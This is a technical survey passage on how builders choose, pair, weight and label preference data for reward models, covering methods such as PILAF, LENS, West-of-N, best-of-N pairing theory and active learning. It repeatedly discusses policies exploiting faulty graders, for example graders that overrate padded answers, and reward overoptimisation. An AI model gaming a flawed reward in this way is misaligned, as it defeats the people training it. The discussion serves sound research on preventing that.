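Even a large pool can leave out something that people care about. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each. The researchers hand-picked three of the four responses, usually to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. They focused on two dimensions from international research on values: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus survival (economic and physical security).

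People in every country differed widely, but the 21 language models the researchers tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. A set of four responses sampled from one model included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, did not consistently make the values more varied, because different wording can still express the same values.

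Someone who would prefer religious comfort after a death but sees four secular replies has to choose on other grounds, such as tone or length. The resulting label is correct but contains no information about that preference. Zhao and colleagues described this cancellation for features shared by all the responses to a prompt.

Fixing this with independent sampling would take many more responses per prompt. If every prompt has the same rate of traditional responses, a 15% chance of at least one in four implies a rate of about 4%, and reaching 60% would take about 23 samples. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although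 the instruction named neither.

To see whether this helped training, they took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and built three sets of responses: independent samples from one model, the original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. A GPT-4o judge labelled each set according to a chosen value. Policies fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the original model only about as often as expected by chance. Those fine-tuned on the third set won roughly 70% to 90% of the time, and the gain extended to values the models already favoured.

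The same judge chose the labels and assessed the results, which isolates the effect of the responses but provides little evidence about human satisfaction. The experiment also trained policies, not a separate reward model. The instruction is to vary values, which would not necessarily produce padded answers, false citations or anything else an optimiser might exploit, so someone building a grader has to specify the kind of variation that matters.

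When many responses already exist, a builder can select a varied set instead of generating more, though this only helps if the collection contains the missing views. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit comments, removes near-duplicates and then favours comments that are close to the request but unlike those already chosen. It draws comments that vary in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any candidate whose similarity to another is 0.8 or higher.

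### PILAF

Sampling from the current policy does not determine how to draw the two responses in a pair. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for this from the implicit score in DPO, β log(π/π₀), which is the same expression as the KL penalty. Responses that training has made more likely have higher implicit scores.

The method defines two variants of the policy:

- π⁺, proportional to π × (π/π₀)^β, which exaggerates the changes made in training, and
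- π⁻, proportional to π × (π₀/π)^β, which partly reverses them.

Half the time, PILAF draws both responses to a prompt from the current policy, π. Otherwise it draws one from π⁺, which shifts π further in the direction training has moved it, and the other from π⁻, which shifts π back. A labeller compares the two responses, and the policy trains on the result. In practice, PILAF applies these shifts token by token. Suppose β, which controls the size of the shift, is 0.1, and training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, with only one alternative token. Then π⁺ gives the token a probability of 0.64, and π⁻ gives it 0.56. These differences accumulate over a long response.

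Pairs whose scores are already far apart give a weak training signal, and the rule compensates by sampling them more often. If the implicit scores of two responses differ by Δ, the slope of the sigmoid is 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)). In its exact form, the rule multiplies the pair's frequency under ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to the inverse of this slope, so the two cancel. That factor is about 5.5 times as large for a pair with a gap of 3 as for a pair with no gap. Feng and colleagues prove that each training step then points, to a first approximation, in the direction that most increases true reward minus the KL penalty.

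They also prove that with enough data, sampling errors are smallest in the directions that matter most to this objective. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model can represent the true reward exactly. The remaining shortfall is on the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. With 8 billion parameters and a few hundred thousand comparisons, that ratio is in the tens of thousands. The result therefore supports the choice of sampling rule but doesn't predict how well it will perform.

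The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model instead of human labellers. The researchers collected a large batch of pairs before each round of training in the iterative version, and new pairs at every step in the online version. The objective below is reward minus 0.1 times KL divergence, and higher is better.

| Source of the two responses | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
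|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit score | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

In the iterative test, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with around 40% less training and therefore fewer labels. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because the variants need both models.

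PILAF cannot improve the first batch of data, because before any training the current and reference policies are identical, and so are both variants. The theory concerns improving the current policy, and a grader trained on these pairs may still be wrong about a policy from much later in training. The tests don't show whether this happens, since they used DPO without a separate grader and used the same reward model for the labels and the final scores.

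### Altered responses and synthetic embeddings

A third source of data is an existing response altered to add a fault, which works only for faults the builder can name. For example, a builder who suspects that the grader overrates padding can add useless references to a good answer and pair the two versions. The versions are otherwise almost identical, so the label isolates the fault.

LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), works on *embeddings* rather than writing new text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally.

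1. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each embedding into a short code, 16 numbers long in their experiments, and to reconstruct it. An extra term in its loss pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. The system adds random noise to the codes, keeps the most plausible results and turns them back into embeddings.
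4. The new embeddings inherit the labels of the originals and form additional pairs, on which a small reward model trains.

The researchers expanded a set of 1,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness eightfold. A gold model scored the responses that each reward model picked from 16 candidates. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20, while the best method that generated new text reached 1.93. Producing the synthetic data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. Adding noise to the embeddings without the autoencoder brought almost no gain.

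In a test with fourfold expansion, noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1. Tao and colleagues prove that the quality gap in a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus two terms, one that grows with the noise and one that grows with the reconstruction error. If the two original responses were close in quality, the guarantee can fail and the inherited label may be wrong.

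LENS also produces only examples similar to the responses it already has. If none of the 1,000 pairs contains a padded answer, small perturbations are unlikely to create one. Any mistake in a human label is repeated in every copy of that pair, and labellers can't check the synthetic examples because they have no text. The method helps most when the goal is to get more from a small dataset rather than to cover outputs unlike any in it.

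### Weighting sources of uneven quality

A dataset from all these sources will contain some pairs that help the reward model and some that harm it. Driss and colleagues learn a weight for each pair from its effect on a small, trusted *target* set. Every weight starts at 1. They train the reward model on the weighted data for part of a run and measure its loss on the target set. They then differentiate through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have altered that loss. They lower the weights of pairs that increased the loss, raise the weights of those that reduced it, and continue training. After several complete runs, they can use the final weights to train a new model.

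A simpler version predicts each weight from embeddings of the prompt and the two responses, so it can weight new data without repeating the process. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The main experiments used target sets of 3,000 expert Arena comparisons and 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Training on the 155,577 Arena comparisons with equal weights gave a loss of 0.663 on held-out technical pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, a substantial gain, but the grader's predictions were still far from certain for most pairs.

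The weights also helped with noisy labels. When the researchers added 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 labelled by people, the equally weighted mixture did no better than the human data alone, but the weighted mixture did better than either source. Weighting also undid the harm from adding bot data in almost all cases. Methods that kept only the highest-scoring examples did worse, and when they discarded most of the data, the remaining preferences tended to favour longer responses.

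Good target data are also good training data, so the two uses compete for the same pairs. Driss and colleagues tried several total numbers of technical pairs and found that the best split reserved only 250 for learning the weights and used the rest for training.

All of this improves the grader on outputs like those in the target set. If the target set has no padded answers, penalising padding adds nothing to a training pair's weight, which then depends on whatever else the grader learns from the pair and can fall to zero. Target pairs drawn from the reference policy would include too few padded answers to matter. A held-out test set from the same source would also have too few, so loss on it can fall while the grader becomes easier to exploit. Driss and colleagues measured held-out loss and model rankings, but did not optimise a policy against their graders.

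The target set should therefore include outputs that the optimiser is likely to reach. The reweighted samples described in the previous section are one source. For example, of 250 target pairs used to determine the weights, 50 could be carefully labelled pairs containing the responses that carried the most weight in those samples. The target set will need new pairs as training uncovers new faults.

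## Choosing which responses to compare

A builder who has several responses to a prompt must decide which two to pair. One common rule is to draw N candidates from a *base distribution*, usually the current policy, and pair the best candidate with another response. Even with the same policy and no labelling mistakes, this rule can lead to different reward models, because N and the choice of rejected response determine which comparisons the data contain.

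Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse four variants:

- *Best-vs-random* pairs the best candidate with another of the N, picked at random.
- *Best-vs-worst* pairs it with the worst of the N.
- *Best-vs-independent* pairs it with a fresh draw from the base distribution.
- *Best-vs-worst-independent* pairs it with the worst of a separate set of N.

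Builders use the first two, which are the same when N = 2. The other two are simplifications that let the researchers derive the learned reward exactly.

### What the reward model learns

Best-vs-independent has the simplest mathematics. Let F be a response's *quantile*, meaning the share of the base distribution that is no better than it, and let p be the response's own probability. It is the best of N candidates with probability F^N − (F − p)^N, since all N must be no better than it and at least one must be that response. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

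r = log{[F^N − (F − p)^N] / p} + constant.

This is the logarithm of how much more often the response appears as the chosen one than as the rejected one. Any single piece of text is rare, so p is tiny and the formula reduces to

r ≈ (N − 1) log F + constant.

This reward puts all responses in the right order. But the gap between two responses' rewards depends only on their ranks in the base distribution, so a 90th-percentile answer gets the same lead over the median answer whether it is slightly or vastly better.

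The *margin* between two responses is the difference between their scores. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the margin is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 at N = 2 and seven times that, or 4.11, at N = 8. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the better response therefore rises from 64% to 98%. Raising N from 2 to 8 without rescaling the scores also makes the KL penalty seven times weaker relative to the scores.

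These margins are finite because a fresh draw beats the best of N in 1/(N + 1) of pairs, or one in three at N = 2. Under the two practical rules, the chosen response is always the better one, so a flexible reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening every gap, and there is no finite solution. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins approach those of the independent variants as N grows. The difference shrinks at a rate of 1/(N − 1) for best-vs-random and exponentially for best-vs-worst.

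### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A larger N makes the correct order easier to learn, since a reward model can make bigger errors before it reverses a pair. But it also removes many comparisons from the data. In best-vs-independent, both responses come from the lower half of the base distribution only if all N candidates and the fresh draw do, which has probability 0.5^(N+1). The table gives the expected number of such pairs in a dataset of 10,000, and the expected number in which both responses are in the top tenth.

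| Pairing rule | N | Both in lower half | Both in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-independent | 2 | 1,250 | 190 |
| Best-vs-independent | 8 | 20 | 570 |
| Best-vs-random | 2 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Best-vs-random | 8 | 39 | 329 |
| Best-vs-worst | 8 | 39 | 0 |

*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons in the data constrain the comparisons that matter later. The concept comes from an earlier framework, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which identifies margin and connectivity as the two factors that govern how efficiently a reward model learns. For any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, let Δf and Δg be the margins they give a pair. Then

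connectivity = min E_data[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²].

Low connectivity means two reward functions can agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Connectivity works like the inverse of D², the coverage measure that Zhao and colleagues defined for single outputs.

Suppose f and g agree on the best and worst quarters of responses but differ by one point on the middle half. Their margins then differ only on pairs with exactly one response from the middle half. Half of randomly drawn pairs meet this condition, but only 19% of best-vs-worst pairs do at N = 8, and 2% at N = 16. If the test pairs are random, connectivity is therefore at most 0.38 at N = 8 and 0.04 at N = 16. At N = 16, the squared error in margins could be 25 times larger on the test pairs than on the training data.

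Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy for best-vs-independent. Its error term is proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity) and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Going from N = 2 to N = 8 multiplies N² by 16, so the error term falls as long as connectivity drops by less than a factor of 16. With enough pairs, the term is small for any N, and extra candidates help little. Their proven upper limit on connectivity includes a part that doesn't shrink with N, so the evidence that connectivity declines as N grows comes mainly from their measurements.

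### How many candidates to draw

Their synthetic experiment used the same 16 items as prompts and responses, and a small neural network as the true reward. With few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points ahead of N = 8. But 16 items allow only 1,920 distinct comparisons, so the largest dataset had about 68 pairs for each, far more than any text dataset has.

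The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from an existing reward model. The researchers trained only a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but required 32,768 responses instead of 16,384. As the data grew, small N reached the accuracy of large N but never exceeded it. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less in this experiment because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible comparisons.

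They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. The advice to use a large N depends on how many comparisons it takes to find the best candidate. They estimate about log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, because every candidate except the winner has to lose once. By that count, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 human comparisons, and the 8,192 pairs only 8,192. A large N saves labelling effort when a person can pick out the best of many candidates almost at a glance, which may be possible with images but isn't with long answers.

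### Shaping the base distribution

A builder can also change the distribution from which candidates come. Pukdee and colleagues define the *between-mass* of two responses as the share of the base distribution that lies between them in quality. In the best-vs-independent formula, the margin is

(N − 1) × log(1 + between-mass / F of the worse response).

Suppose a harmful answer is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 30th. At N = 4, the margin between them is 3 log 3, or 3.30. If the builder doubles the frequency of the mediocre answers between them, the margin rises to 3 log 5, or 4.83. The same share of answers between two responses produces a smaller margin at higher percentiles. At N = 2, the margin is 0.69 between the 10th and 20th percentiles but only 0.12 between the 80th and 90th.

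The researchers tested this idea by making responses in one quality band more or less common, then drawing pairs by best-vs-random at N = 4. Each band covered 30 percentiles, and their acceptance rule raised its share to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%. They trained each reward model on 512 pairs and averaged the results over ten runs.

The safety test used prompts with responses annotated for harmlessness. Accuracy improved most when low-scoring responses became more common. It fell when they became rarer, and fell substantially when high-scoring responses became more common. All three results match the prediction, so this test supports it more strongly than the others do.

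For reasoning, the researchers used the GSM8K mathematics problems. Making high-scoring responses more common lowered accuracy, as predicted, but making medium-scoring ones rarer raised it. To reconcile this with the theory, they note that the policy's responses were already concentrated at the high scores typical of correct answers. That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. They also kept only test pairs where the labelling reward model scored the correct answer at least two points higher, so the test excludes the cases that this model gets wrong.

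The evidence is weakest for the general test, on UltraFeedback. Adding responses in several middle and high score bands reduced accuracy, and removing them increased it. The researchers interpret this as a benefit from spreading responses over a wider range, but acknowledge that the score distributions support this less strongly here. With ten altered distributions for each task, some apparent gains could also be due to chance. None of these experiments included policy training, so they show effects only on pairwise accuracy.

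### Wide gaps protect against bad labels

So far every label has followed the true reward. When a fallible grader labels the pairs, wide gaps have another advantage, because the grader is less likely to get them wrong. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used this to add self-labelled pairs to a reward model's training data. They trained a preference model on half of the human comparisons in the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. They then used that model to select the best and worst of 64 new summaries for each remaining prompt, and trained a second reward model on equal parts human-labelled and self-labelled pairs. The table compares this with other ways of choosing self-labelled pairs. The win rate is how often the summary each reward model ranked best out of 64 beat a single summary from the unoptimised policy.

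| Training data | Held-out accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With self-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With self-labelled best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With self-labelled best-vs-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Random pairs made the reward model slightly worse because the labels contained too many mistakes. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, where the labels had no such mistakes, best-vs-worst beat best-vs-random only on small datasets. The advantage of pairs with the widest gaps may therefore depend a good deal on label quality.

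Pace and colleagues prove that if the labelling model's predicted probabilities are always within ε of the truth, a best-vs-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of candidates, N, becomes large. This is a strong condition because the bound must hold for every response. If one answer in a thousand is padded, 6.2% of 64-candidate pools will contain a padded answer, and the padding-prone grader from earlier sections would label it the best. About 620 of 10,000 new pairs would then train the next reward model to favour padding. The researchers acknowledge the danger of exploiting the labelling model in this way, though they saw no sign of it up to N = 64.

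Builders still favour wide gaps. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards pairs below a minimum score difference and keeps the four widest for each instruction. Each response can appear in at most two pairs, so four pairs include at least four different responses, and a single best answer can't appear in all of them. The adaptive methods DRTS and DeltaUCB, which the next section covers, also look for wide gaps.

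### The case for comparing the best responses

Optimisation moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs, and wide-gap pairs provide little practice in telling those apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors there are the main cause of overoptimisation. They measure true quality by rank in the reference policy's outputs, from 0 to 1, and assume that the grader's scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the true quality of responses that the grader scores u, the optimal KL-penalised policy has average quality

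∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to high scores. At β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's outputs come from the top tenth of the grader's ranking and only 0.7% from the bottom half. Average quality is 0.900 with a perfect grader. It drops only to 0.898 if the grader ranks the bottom half in reverse order, but to 0.595 if it reverses the top half. The policy's KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect these ranking errors.

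Two assumptions limit this conclusion. The grader that reverses the bottom half still scores all of it below the top half, so it has already learned the coarse distinction that wide pairs teach. The theory also assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, but a grader that overrates padding scores two equally good answers differently. The errors that matter are among the responses the *grader* ranks highest, some of which may be poor. A dataset of only excellent responses would leave such errors uncorrected.

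To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt, then examine two responses and revise the rubric to tell them apart. In the iterative version, they scored all the candidates with the current rubric and used the top two as the next pair. For one medical question, two answers tied at 18 out of 20. After a revision that included a new criterion about urgent imaging, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

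They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each set of rubrics. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from a pool of 16 leading models. The table shows results on health questions. The win rate is against a stronger version of the policy. The last two columns give the rubrics' accuracy on pairs from that stronger version and from the original policy, counting ties as errors.

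| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great, diverse | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the diverse, repeatedly refined rubrics did not decline until late in training.

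Comparing one good pair with one great pair isolates response quality. The great pair does better by 4.1 points on health and 3.1 on finance, but by only 0.3 on one of the two general prompt sets. The larger gains also involve more rounds of refinement, and the experiment had no condition with four good pairs. Diversity improved the policy while slightly lowering accuracy on stronger responses, so accuracy on those responses can't fully explain the gains. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, although results on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, followed the same broad pattern.

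These results don't transfer directly to ordinary reward models. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy won 22.4% of comparisons, against 26.8% with pairs from the policy itself. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at 0.303. The researchers conclude that the reward model learned superficial features that a judge favors from the stronger model's responses. They think written criteria are less vulnerable to this problem because they restrict the grader to relevant qualities.

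*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) offers some evidence against paying for pairs of high-quality responses. In DPO tests with 2,000 pairs, the score difference between the two responses mattered much more than their absolute quality. But the two responses in each close pair had identical scores, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. The test therefore provides little evidence about correctly labelled close pairs.

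### Accuracy without separation

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the responses the policy is likely to write. If a grader scores those responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the policy gets almost no signal to change, even if the grader ranks them perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum.

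An experiment tested the theory using reward models trained on datasets with between 0% and 100% of their pairs from the policy itself. It also tested a version of the gold reward with smaller gaps between scores but the same ranking. After the scores were normalised to a common scale, the variance was 0.63 for the model trained only on the policy's own pairs, 0.31 for the model trained on none of them, and 0.11 for the compressed gold reward. The compressed reward was 100% accurate, but training on it improved true quality much more slowly than training on reward models that were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's outputs. Even the uncompressed gold reward, with a variance of 0.26, did worse than one of the learned models during the first couple of passes over the prompts.

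After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and 0.94 with a measure combining variance with accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. In longer runs, true quality stopped improving sooner with the less accurate reward models, and some may have reduced it. Accuracy limits how far a policy can safely be trained, and variance affects how quickly it reaches that limit. Best-of-n only requires ranking responses correctly, so a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for it.

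Variance depends on the policy as well as the grader, and Razin and colleagues found that different policies learned best from different reward models. The reward model that works best for a given policy may also change during training. Under the best-vs-independent formula, the standard deviation of scores within the top tenth of responses is only 3% of that across all responses, whatever N is. A policy that has learned to write mostly top-tenth responses would receive nearly the same reward for each of them. Best-vs-worst-independent in theory has larger margins between top responses, but its data contain almost no pairs from which to learn them.

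### A rule for mixing wide and close pairs

*RightDiff* (2026), a method for training language-model judges, uses both broad and difficult comparisons. The method first trains the judge on 50,000 comparisons covering conversation, mathematics and code, then on 5,000 "boundary" pairs, which the judge answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The responses in these pairs are hard for this judge to tell apart, but they need not be excellent or similar in quality.

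A builder of a reward model could combine the findings as follows:

1. Spend most of the labels on wide-gap pairs from the current policy until the grader reliably separates good responses from poor ones. Best-vs-worst suits a small dataset or an unreliable labeller. With thousands of well-labelled pairs, best-vs-random does about as well and includes more comparisons near the top.
2. Draw new responses from the policy, rank them with the grader and label pairs from among the highest few. Begin with about one close pair for every ten wide ones.
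3. Make sure that some of the close pairs contain an answer that ranks high because of a suspected fault, such as padding, alongside a sound one.
4. Limit how often any response appears, and measure accuracy on wide and close pairs separately. If accuracy on the close pairs stays near chance, check the labels before buying more.

The experiments support using wide gaps to learn from few or noisy labels, and comparisons among strong responses to refine rubrics. The rest is inference, because no experiment described here varied the mix of wide and close pairs for a reward model and then optimised a policy against that model. The one-to-ten ratio follows *RightDiff*'s practice, and the reason for drawing close pairs from the policy itself is that Gemini's answers gave poor results.

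## Deciding which comparisons to label, and who labels them

The pairing rules in the previous section treat every prompt alike. A builder can instead let a partly trained grader decide which comparisons people should label next, an approach called *active learning*. With an existing pool of prompts and responses, it works in a loop:

1. Train a grader on the labels collected so far, in a form that gives an uncertainty along with each score.
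2. Rate every candidate pair with an *acquisition rule*, a formula for how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Send the best-rated pairs to labellers as a batch.
4. Add the new labels to the data, retrain the grader and return to step 2.

Choosing comparisons carefully could save labeling time. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. If better selection made a third of those labels unnecessary, labelers could spend seven and a half minutes on each of the rest in the same total time.

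### Lack of data and real disagreement

A grader may give two responses equal chances of winning because it lacks data or because raters are evenly split. In the first case its uncertainty is *epistemic*, and more labels would reduce it. In the second it is *aleatoric*, and more labels would only confirm the split. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75%, so real disagreement is common in preference data.

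An *ensemble*, a group of graders trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, can help separate the two. A standard measure of what a label would teach is

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The table applies it to three pairs, using four graders that each predict how likely the first response is to win.

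| Situation | Predictions | Average | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly, and the graders know it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| The graders disagree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| The graders agree, rightly or wrongly | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits |

*Uncertainty sampling*, an older rule, is based only on the average, so it treats the first two pairs the same and would use half its labels on a question where more labels add no information.

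Training many complete language models takes a lot of compute, so recent systems mostly share one language model among many small networks, called heads, that each turn its internal representation into a score. Such a system is one kind of *epistemic neural network*, a network that takes an index as an extra input and gives a different plausible score for each index. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used 100 heads, which added less than 5% to the size of the model. Each head is the sum of a network with fixed random weights and a network that learns. The learning part can offset the random part on familiar responses, so the heads come to agree there, but their scores spread out on unfamiliar responses because the random parts still differ.

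With preference pairs, only score differences affect the loss, so two heads could agree on every comparison while one gives scores ten points higher throughout. That gap would look like uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps every head's scores centred near zero. Another penalty, which fades as data accumulate, holds each head near its own random starting point so that the heads don't all converge on the same answer.

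### Mixed results from labelling the most uncertain pairs

Christiano and colleagues chose queries by ensemble disagreement in their original robot and Atari experiments, and by Gleave and Irving's count this helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving then tested selection rules on language, using the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They drew 16 comparisons at a time and revealed the human label for the one the rule favoured, until they had 4,096 labels. Uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a rule based on one randomly chosen ensemble member all failed to beat random selection by a significant margin.

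Their set-up left little room for selection to help. The grader had 417 million parameters and reached only about 62% accuracy even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons. Selection was also limited to existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that newly generated pairs might be more informative.

Melo and colleagues found another cause. Ensemble rules choose pairs as if the grader were retrained after every label, but in practice labellers receive large batches. Suppose a pool contains six pairs for one confusing prompt. Labelling one might resolve the grader's uncertainty about the other five, but a rule that picks the whole batch at once would select all six. In their experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by uncertainty were distinct.

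Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

value of a pair = information from its label + β × diversity of the selected prompts.

Here β balances the two terms. The diversity term is high for a prompt whose embedding lies in a sparse part of the pool with few selected prompts nearby. The method updates this term after each choice, which takes little compute because it only requires counting neighbours. It leaves the uncertainty estimates unchanged until the grader is retrained.

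On the same Reddit summarisation data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer. Selecting by uncertainty alone again gave no benefit on the Reddit data, even with a base model of 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. This makes redundancy a better explanation for the earlier failure than model size. However, Melo and colleagues measured only how well the grader predicted human choices, and did not train a policy. They also warn that the diversity term may favour nonsensical prompts if these are widely scattered among the embeddings.

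The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of a conventional system trained on 200,000. For each prompt, their 9-billion-parameter policy generated 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. They requested a label for the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the 100 heads. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

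That conventional system collected all its responses from the original policy, whereas the new one updated the policy and the grader after every 64 labels. A version that updated the same way but picked pairs at random also did much better than the conventional system, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The widely quoted 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to a million labels. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also used to measure the final win rates. Its choices were noisy in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but real raters may share mistakes that such a simulator would not reproduce.

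### Four acquisition rules

Information about the grader isn't the only thing that a rule can seek. Some rules look for the best responses, and others for wide gaps in quality. Suppose an ensemble gives five responses to one prompt these scores and plausible ranges, each range extending one or two standard deviations either side of the mean:

| Response | Mean score | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
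|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| E | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

*InfoMax* picks the pair whose winning probability has the widest range. C's score minus D's could be anywhere from −2.2 to 3.0, so the probability that C wins could be from 10% to 95%. No other pair has a range nearly as wide, so *InfoMax* chooses C and D.

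*Double Thompson sampling* draws a random score for each response from its range and picks the response with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different response scores highest. In this example it almost always chooses A and B. The rule comes from *duelling bandits*, the study of how to find the best option through pairwise comparisons. Comparing the leading candidates makes sense for that goal.

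*Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) makes one draw to pick the highest-scoring response and another to pick the lowest. It chooses A and E about 72% of the time and sometimes picks B instead of A or D instead of E.

*DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one range to the bottom of another. A could beat D by 3.5 points and E by only 3.4, so it chooses A and D. D has a higher mean score than E, but its score is much more uncertain, so the bottom of its range is lower.

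### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules in one pipeline. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, a rule chose two of the 30 responses, and the language model Qwen 3 235B labelled the better one. The researchers retrained the ensemble after each batch of 64 prompts. They then used each completed dataset to train a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. They also fine-tuned a policy on the same dataset with DPO and measured its average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality.

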